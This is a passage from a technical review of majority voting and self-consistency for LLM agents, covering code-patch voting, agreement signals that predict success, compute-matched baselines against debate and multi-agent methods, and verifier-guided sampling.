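The argument confuses dependence between steps in one run with dependence between runs. An early mistake makes later mistakes in the same run more likely, but a run-level vote compares the final answers of separate runs. If three out of ten runs begin with the wrong search and never recover, the other seven can still outvote them. The vote fails when the most common final answer is wrong, for example because most runs make the same early mistake.

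Mehta's own measurements give the explanation little support. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5, and Llama gained the most from voting. Mehta also tested whether agreement at the second step predicts a correct final answer. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

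Longer runs are a further check, because an early mistake has more steps in which to mislead the agent. On the three short-answer benchmarks that Lee, Yen and colleagues used, the average run took between 21 and 71 steps. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp-Plus asks similar questions about a fixed collection of documents, and HLE contains expert-level academic questions. The table shows accuracy with one run and with a majority vote over eight:

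| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% → 32.7% | 49.1% → 59.3% | 25.0% → 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% → 47.3% | 58.7% → 66.7% | 39.4% → 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% → 60.7% | 64.2% → 68.7% | 45.7% → 53.5% |

Gains of 1.5 to 10.5 points are well above most of Mehta's, so long sequences of actions do not by themselves make voting useless.

Weighting each vote by the agent's stated confidence in its answer did much better on BrowseComp, raising GLM-4.7-Flash to 50.7%, though it had added almost nothing for single answers. One likely reason is that agents that reach a limit have to guess. In the Qwen runs on BrowseComp, about 15% exceeded the limit on text length and another 15% the limit on tool calls, and each then had one last chance to answer. Low stated confidence can identify these guesses, so weighting can reduce their influence on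 the vote, much as *Aviary* removed unfinished runs before voting.

The comparison with single answers also involves models released years apart. Mehta compares gains of 0 to 2 points with the 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues reported for single answers in 2022. Newer models gain less even when they take no actions. In Loo's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from repeated single calls.

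Differences in wording probably also hid some of the benefit. Mehta marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. Among the hardest questions, this method marked 52 cases as consistently wrong, but about 30% of them were right answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", according to the only person who checked them.

The same problem seems to have split votes. On 21 yes-or-no questions, Llama's answers were right in 80.0% of runs, but its most common answer to each question appeared in only 62.4% of runs on average. If all right answers to a question had counted as the same answer, that average would have been at least 80%. Either the program counted differently worded right answers as different, or the marking accepted some wrong ones. Splitting votes this way would make voting look weaker and lower the filter's coverage.

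### Why the two studies differ

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because all runs that pick option B count as votes for the same answer. *Aviary* also removed runs without an answer and used up to 32 runs, compared with Mehta's three to ten.

Starting accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. With one run, the trained Llama agent answered about 72% of LitQA2 questions correctly, the same as Gemini on HotpotQA, but Gemini gained nothing from voting. How accuracy is distributed across questions matters more, because voting changes nothing on questions that an agent always gets right or always gets wrong. On more than half of the questions, three of Mehta's models followed at most two routes in their ten runs, so voting could correct little.

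Model size may also matter, but *Aviary* found gains for agents using both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small trained model.

### Voting on code patches

Bug fixing is a good test of run-level voting because several attempts at a bug often include a correct patch. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. A single run solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of the eight runs solved 79.0%. Choosing among the eight patches could therefore add at most 12 percentage points. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that voting may miss correct answers that are rare or take many forms.

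*Agentless* (2024) introduced a widely copied way to vote on patches. The method first runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that fail the fewest. It then runs a new test that reproduces the bug and keeps only the patches that fix it. Finally, it removes differences in spacing, line breaks and comments from the remaining patches and picks the most frequent one. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that other systems on the leaderboards use looser comparisons. Augment Agent prompts OpenAI's o1 to pick the majority solution from the patches, and SIMA chooses the patch whose embedding is closest to the others.

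Exact comparison is a poor fit because there are many ways to fix the same bug. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared patches from four models after removing superficial differences. Even the two most similar models submitted the same patch on only 36% to 37% of the issues both had solved. Runs of one model may match more often, but these results show that correct patches can easily split a vote.

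Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on three collections of patches. For SWE-bench Verified they pooled one patch per bug from each of six systems, and for a multilingual version they pooled seven. Voting across systems is not self-consistency, but the third collection comes closer. It contains ten patches from one repair system for each of 371 Java bugs in a benchmark called Defects4J. The table shows how many bugs each way of choosing a patch solved:

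| Way of choosing | SWE-bench Verified (500) | SWE-bench Multilingual (300) | Defects4J (371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among distinct patches | 388 | 212 | 47 |
| Most frequent patch | 384 | 217 | 74 |
| Most frequent patch after running existing tests | 392 | 222 | 84 |
| Patch most similar to the others | 403 | 219 | 73 |

On SWE-bench Verified, voting on exact matches did slightly worse than choosing a patch at random. Comparing patches by how much text they share solved 19 more bugs than exact matching. The pool contained a correct patch for 443 bugs, and every method in the table missed at least 40 of them.

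The large gain on Defects4J overstates the benefit of voting, because the random baseline chooses among distinct patches and ignores how often each one occurred. Suppose six of ten samples are the same correct patch and the other four are all different and wrong. A random sample is right 60% of the time, but a random choice among the five distinct patches is right only 20% of the time. The best single source in the pool solved 62 bugs, so the vote's advantage over one attempt was probably closer to 12 bugs than 27. Running the tests helped most on this benchmark, since about half of the patches did not compile.

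Voting can also work on parts of patches. In one Django bug, a program started a database tool without the settings it needed, and the fix required edits in two places. All six submitted patches failed. Some made only the first edit and others only the second, and each edit appeared in three patches. PatchFusion, a method built by Yang and colleagues, keeps edits found in several patches and drops the rest. It combined the two edits into a working patch.

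Combining parts of different plans can produce a plan that no run would have proposed, as in the trip that went over budget. To prevent this, PatchFusion combines edits only under strict conditions, such as requiring support from at least two patches. Across the three collections, combining edits fixed 20 bugs and broke none. Most of PatchFusion's success came from its other stages, which group similar patches and choose one from the best group. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 421 bugs without combining edits and 426 when it combined them.

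Once tests have removed the obvious failures, choosing the most frequent answer can work as well as having a model choose. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) generated 60 patches per issue and ran tests on them. Choosing the most frequent remaining patch solved 46.0% of issues, compared with 45.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked the patches and 36.4% with a model trained to score them. But neither voting nor testing protects against what *EGSS* (2026) calls consensus errors, in which several runs produce the same plausible but wrong fix that also passes the available tests.

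### Which kind of agreement predicts success

A filter can compare final answers, actions or whole runs, and the choice matters most for agents that work through tools. For example, an agent may end every run with the message "Your refund has been issued" after refunding a different amount each time.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, by Dylan Bouchard and Mohit Singh Chauhan, compared these signals for five models on four sets of tasks, including customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. For each task, the agent made one run with greedy decoding and three more with random sampling. The researchers tested how well agreement between the first run and the other three predicted whether the first run had succeeded.

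| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final messages contradict each other | 3 runs, plus 6 checks by a small model | 0.603 |
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
| Whether a judge model thinks the runs had the same outcome | 3 runs, plus 3 judge calls | 0.686 |
| The agent's own assessment of its run | 1 model call | 0.691 |
| Similarity of the actions taken | 3 runs | 0.705 |

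Agreement between final messages was the weakest signal on average. The small differences at the bottom of the table mean less, because the averages use the best measure in each group for each model and set of tasks. This favours the actions, because there were four measures of similar actions and only one based on a judge.

One of the best action measures divides the number of tools that two runs have in common by the number that appear in either. It ignores the order of the calls and their arguments, so a £20 refund and a £200 refund count as identical. The judge model can detect such a difference because it reads both runs in full. Bouchard and Chauhan checked its verdicts against the final databases for 1,365 pairs of runs. When the judge classified two runs as having the same outcome, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 93% of the pairs that had the same outcome.

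No signal worked in every setting. The judge's verdicts predicted success with an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, but 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on telecoms tasks, where high agreement was a sign of failure. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so most of the pairs that the judge compared were two failures. The 0.342 is uncertain because it is based on about 12 successes, but any filter that requires agreement will accept the failures of an agent that usually fails in the same way.

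The agent's own assessment did about as well as the similarity of actions and took much less computation. On HotpotQA, however, Mehta found that the model's stated confidence did worse than agreement between runs, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 compared with 0.65 to 0.74. The two studies used different tasks and asked the model for its assessment in different ways. Bouchard and Chauhan gave the model the record of its run, along with the company's rules and descriptions of the tools to check its work against.

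More detailed comparisons of actions may predict better. *GraphACM* (2026) uses a graph to measure how consistent an agent's actions are across runs. Its AUROC averaged 0.811 over three models and three benchmarks, including a simulated household and an online shop. A baseline measure of consistency averaged 0.729, and the gap is larger than the margins of error. Some tasks that the agents never solved still had high consistency scores.

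All of these agreement measures need several finished runs, which is expensive when runs are long. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained a small network to estimate, from the current point in a run, how far two independent continuations would diverge. It estimates

$$U(s,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

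where $s$ is the history so far, and $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions that the two continuations take $t$ steps later. The distance $d$ is 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later disagreements less weight. Once the network is trained, a single pass through it gives a score at any step without any extra runs.

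Abichandani and colleagues used this score to train agents to be more consistent, not to decide when an agent should abstain. Training reduced variation between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and progress on the tasks improved in all eight. As a filter, the score would have the same weakness as the others, because an agent that always makes the same mistake has a divergence of zero.

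## Self-consistency as the baseline other methods must beat

Self-consistency is the simplest way to use extra model calls. A more complicated method that also makes many calls, such as a debate between agents, should do better than a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. Comparing the method with a single call mixes up its benefit with the benefit of extra computation.

### A gain that disappears at equal budget

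Suppose a new method called Panel asks three copies of a model to answer a question. Each copy revises its answer twice after reading all three answers, and a judge then picks the best one, for a total of ten calls. On a test of 100 questions, Panel gets 70 right and a single call gets 60, so Panel's developers report a gain of ten points.

Now suppose the model always gets 50 of the questions right and always gets 30 wrong. It gets the other 20 right half the time and never gives the same wrong answer to one of them twice. On those 20, a vote over ten samples needs only two correct samples to win, and the probability of getting at least two is $1 - 11/2^{10} = 0.99$. The vote also scores about 70, so the revising and judging added nothing beyond what voting achieves.

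Ten samples also use fewer tokens than Panel. If a question takes 200 tokens and an answer takes 500, an independent sample uses 700 tokens. Panel's six revisions and its judge must each read three answers as well, so each of these calls uses 2,200 tokens. In total, Panel uses 17,500 tokens per question, as many as 25 independent samples. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, the same money buys about 14 samples. A comparison should state whether it holds calls, tokens or money equal.

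In this example, no vote of any size would answer more than 70 questions correctly. To beat a large vote, Panel would have to solve some of the 30 questions the model always gets wrong.

### What a fair baseline fixes and reports

| What to fix and report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model | A method that combines several models should face a vote by the strongest of them. |
| Prompt | A better prompt can produce the whole gain. |
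| Number of samples, $N$ | Too few samples understate what voting can do. On hard tasks a larger vote can do worse, so several values are better than one. |
| Temperature | Near zero, the samples are almost identical and the vote is worth little more than one call. |
| Total tokens | The total should include input tokens and any calls that group, judge or check the samples. |
| Rule for equivalent outputs | Strict matching splits votes, and loose matching can merge different actions. |
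| Tie-breaking | Ties are common in small votes. Counting them as losses lowers the score. |
| Where the vote takes place | A vote at each step, on late branches or on complete runs corrects different mistakes. |
| Repeated seeds | Repeats show how much a score changes by chance. |

Token counts are a better basis for comparing methods than sample counts. On one checkers puzzle, LEAD beat a vote but used more than four times as many tokens, whereas CATTS added an arbiter's calls to a vote and still used fewer tokens per task. The vote should also be tuned as much as the method it is compared with, on tasks separate from the final test.

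### Debate and other multi-agent methods

In a multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Anchan and Sen review the evidence on whether such systems are worth their cost. They cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which self-consistency beat six automatically designed multi-agent systems on almost every test, often at less than a tenth of their cost. Many of those systems did little more than collect several answers and combine them.

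In the same study, a multi-agent system clearly beat self-consistency on a task involving several investors' transactions, buried in long tables of prices. The system, designed by experts, gave each investor to a fresh set of agents and raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 with self-consistency to 96.5. It cost $555, compared with $478 for self-consistency, so extra spending cannot explain much of the gain. With GPT-4o, an older model, the same design raised the score only from 22.1 to 22.6, because dividing the work does not help if the agents cannot do their own parts.

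There is also a theoretical reason to doubt debate, in which agents exchange arguments but receive no new evidence. According to Anchan and Sen, Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, debate does not raise the agents' average belief in the right answer above its first-round level.

Kankariya and Arık (2026) report better results for PoTRE, a system whose agents work in different ways. One agent debates with a critic, one plans with a small team, one picks the best of eight samples and one reasons step by step. A final call combines their answers. The table compares PoTRE with a single call and with two votes. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the set of expert academic questions, ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with coloured grids, and PRBench Finance requires long written answers, which a model grades against a list of criteria.

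| Benchmark | Gemini model | One call | Vote over 8 | Vote over 16 | PoTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3 Flash | 35.4% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.1 Pro | 42.2% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 Flash | 19.2% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| PRBench Finance | 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.393 |

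PoTRE scores 19.2 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the baseline of a single call, with both Flash and Pro. Compared with a vote over 16 samples, it solves two more of the 120 puzzles with Flash and two fewer with Pro. Much of its gain over a single call comes from the prompt. PoTRE's step-by-step agent, which gives only one answer, solved 74.2% of the puzzles with Pro, 15 points more than the baseline.

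The gain on Humanity's Last Exam with Pro is more convincing. PoTRE scores 3.8 points above the better vote on 2,500 questions, and each score has a standard error of about one point. Kankariya and Arık say that PoTRE uses similar or fewer tokens than large votes.

The finance scores are a poor test of voting because long written answers almost never match. Choosing a sample at random would score as well on average as a single call with the same prompt, yet voting scored worse than a single call for all three Gemini models. Either the vote used a different prompt or its selection rule favoured weaker answers. Universal self-consistency, which does not need matching answers, would have been a fairer baseline.

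### One agent that works for longer

Instead of drawing $N$ samples, a program can let one agent think for $N$ times as long. Anchan and Sen model this choice for a single step. They assume that an agent makes fewer errors as it thinks for longer, but never fewer than some minimum, because some mistakes survive any amount of thought. In their example, the error rate after $b$ units of thinking is

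$$\varepsilon(b) = 0.08 + 0.22\,e^{-b}$$

This gives 16.1% after one unit and 8.1% after five, and it never falls below 8%.

A vote has a minimum error rate too, because its samples share some mistakes. In the example, there is a probability $\rho$ that all the samples have the same outcome, right or wrong. Otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The correlation between any two samples is then $\rho$. For an odd number of samples, each with error rate $\varepsilon$, the vote fails with probability

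$$\rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\Pr(\text{more than half of } N \text{ independent samples are wrong})$$

Adding samples shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves $\rho\varepsilon$. A very large vote therefore beats the single agent if $\rho \times 0.161 < 0.08$, which requires a correlation below 0.497.

| | Error rate with 5 units | Error rate with a very large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, correlation 0 | 3.2% | 0% |
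| Vote, correlation 0.2 | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Vote, correlation 0.5 | 9.7% | just over 8.0% |
| Vote, correlation 0.8 | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| One agent | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The threshold of about 0.5 is specific to this example. If long thinking could bring the error rate down to 1% instead of 8%, voting would do worse than thinking at any correlation above 0.11. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, one sample with reasoning beat a vote over eight samples without it.

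Correlation alone also doesn't determine how accurate voting is, because two models with the same correlation can differ in the share of questions on which most samples are wrong. Anchan and Sen derive an upper limit for that share. If samples are wrong 5.5% of the time and have a correlation of 0.12, a majority vote over many samples is wrong 0.7% of the time when the correlation comes from a shared outcome, as above, and at most 3.1% of the time otherwise. The statistical model also counts every wrong sample as a vote for the same answer, so it understates the accuracy of voting on tasks where wrong answers differ.

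### An agent that beat a 20-sample vote

An agent can use its extra calls to run subroutines as well as to think. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reasoning Primitives from Agent Traces*, built one that learns its subroutines from successful runs. A general-purpose agent attempted 75 training problems for each kind of task. A program kept the runs that ended in the right answer, and a model labelled each piece of reasoning by its purpose, such as checking an alibi. The model then described the five most common kinds of reasoning, and these descriptions became the subroutines. On new problems, the agent calls a subroutine by name, and a separate model call carries out its description.

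Lei and colleagues compared this agent with a vote over 20 chain-of-thought samples from the same model, DeepSeek-V3. The questions were about long stories. Some asked who had committed a murder, and others asked where a character believed an object to be.

| Method | Murder: accuracy | Murder: tokens | Object: accuracy | Object: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 60.0% | 1,800 | 39.6% | 1,500 |
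| Vote over 20 samples | 66.0% | about 38,000 | 45.3% | about 32,000 |
| One program, written and run | 67.0% | 3,000 | 60.4% | 2,700 |
| Agent with subroutines | 75.0% | 41,900 | 68.9% | 18,900 |

The vote's token counts are based on Lei and colleagues' estimate that it uses 21 times the compute of one sample. By that estimate, the vote and the agent used similar numbers of tokens on the murder stories, where the vote scored 9.0 points lower. On the object stories, the vote used about two thirds more tokens than the agent and still scored 23.6 points lower.

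The comparison leaves out the tokens used for learning. The general-purpose agent used about 27,000 tokens per murder story, so 75 training runs took about two million. That adds 20,000 tokens to each of the 100 test questions, though the amount per question would shrink with further use. The agent also benefited from knowing which training answers were right, so majority voting with a few solved examples in the prompt would be a closer comparison.

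The 9-point gap may be chance. The agent's lead over a single sample on the same 100 questions was 15 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 26, so a smaller lead on so few questions is uncertain. The agent also averaged 71.0% over three repeats, lower than the 75.0% in the table. The 23.6-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

The third row of the table gives another reason to be cautious about relying on votes. On the object stories, a single call that wrote a Python program beat the 20-sample vote by 15 points and used less than a tenth of the tokens.

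### Rescues and regressions

A method that changes the outcome of a vote can both correct and introduce mistakes. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call any such change an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions on $N$ questions, accuracy changes by $(R-D)/N$. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

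One study tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions, starting from a vote over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so an arbiter that must choose from the samples cannot correct the other 57%.

Ma and Zhang therefore generated eight more answers and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. In one version, the same model reasoned through the question eight more times. In another, it wrote eight programs whose outputs were the answers. The table gives the results per 100 questions.

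| Answers that must agree | Reasoning: overrides | Reasoning: net gain | Programs: overrides | Programs: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 5.0 | 2.15 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 2.59 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.52 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.70 |

Both versions add eight model responses, so the programs did better with the same number of calls. The programs' errors were less like those of the original samples. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new answers were the same wrong answer 31% of the time with more reasoning and 11% with programs.

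Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with one model, Ma and Zhang either ran the same programs or asked the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never overrode the vote. But the overrides in that test came from only five questions, and even in the main experiment, unanimous agreement among the programs changed the vote on only eight.

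Rules with similar net gains in accuracy can differ in how many regressions they cause, so it helps to count rescues and regressions separately. Requiring five programs to agree gave 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 questions, and requiring six gave 2.59 rescues and no regressions. An agent that issues refunds should use the stricter rule, because each regression would be a wrong payment that the vote had avoided.

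Answers from a stronger model produced far more rescues, up to 9.04 per 100 questions, but that method should be compared with the stronger model on its own. R1-8B scored 69.6% with a vote over 16 samples. Overrides from eight Qwen3-30B answers raised this by 14.0 points, to 83.6%. A vote over those eight Qwen answers alone scored 84.0%, so the 16 samples from the weaker model gave no benefit.

Many studies of debate omit the same baseline. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Siding with the lone model in exactly those 175 cases would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

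A model that read and judged the debates caused more regressions than rescues. A small statistical classifier did better, with about four rescues for every regression. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone model had kept its position and whether the others had changed theirs without a new argument.

He and colleagues argue that the judge failed because it shares the debaters' blind spots, and that a classifier avoids them. But eight of the classifier's 22 features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments. Its more important advantage may be that it learned from debates whose right answers were known. They also chose the classifier's threshold separately for each benchmark to maximise the gain. This favours the classifier, because a threshold high enough to overturn nothing guarantees a gain of at least zero. Each debate takes nine model answers before any judging,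 so a vote over nine or more samples from the strongest debater would be the natural comparison.

### Checks that add information

Running a program helps most when the task includes a way to check the result. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used puzzles that each come with about three solved examples. Their agents wrote programs to solve each puzzle and ran them on the examples, which exposed most of the wrong programs. Choosing the programs that did best on the examples achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have achieved.

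Moghe and Chin's best system solved 67.25% of 400 puzzles at $0.62 each, compared with 15.5% for a single direct answer from the same model and 30.0% for a single answer with written reasoning. It could submit two answers per puzzle, whereas the baselines ran at temperature zero and so effectively had one. None of the four methods they compared used voting. A fair voting baseline would spend $0.62 per puzzle on sampling programs, discard those that fail the examples, and vote on the outputs of the rest.

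Most tasks have no solved examples, but a second model can serve as an imperfect verifier. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two such verifiers while a small model is still writing its reasoning. One estimates the probability $V$ that the latest step is correct. The other estimates the probability $Q$ that the reasoning so far will lead to the right answer, which catches steps that are correct but make no progress, such as restating the problem.

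The small model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to trust the verifiers. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, giving more weight to those with higher scores. For example, if two proposals both have a $V$ of 0.9, but $Q$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, their products are 0.45 and 0.36. With $\alpha = 10$, the program would almost certainly reject both. If it rejected all five proposals, it would then be about nine times as likely to pick the first as the second. The program writes five complete solutions this way and takes an ordinary majority vote on their answers.

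The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths, science, commonsense and logic questions. The generator was Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, and the verifiers came from a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives estimated compute relative to the plain vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 0.05 |
| Majority vote over 25 samples | 56.2% | 14,778 | 1 |
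| Vote over 25 samples, weighted by the verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 | 5.7 |
| Beam search that keeps the steps with the highest $V$ | 46.0% | 19,837 | 7.6 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1% | 15,179 | 6.5 |

Weighting votes by the generator's own probabilities rarely helped in earlier studies, but here weighting them by a separate verifier's scores added 3.2 points. Also using the verifier to guide the reasoning added another 3.7 points. Beam search did worse than a single sample because it always keeps the highest-scoring steps, including those the verifier wrongly rates highly. Accepting steps with probability proportional to their scores makes the method less sensitive to these mistakes.

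Fadeeva and colleagues report the best of four values of $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks. The lowest, $\alpha = 1$, scored 59.5%, about the same as the weighted vote.

Guided self-consistency and the plain vote generated almost the same number of tokens, but the guided version used about 6.5 times the compute because its larger verifiers read every proposed step. With that much compute, the plain vote could draw about 160 samples, but this would probably not close the 6.9-point gap between the two methods, since going from 5 samples to 25 gained only 3.2 points. A vote by a larger model would be a harder test. With the same compute, a 7-billion-parameter model could generate about 35 answers of similar length, and comparing its vote with guided self-consistency would show whether the larger model is more useful for checking answers or for producing them.
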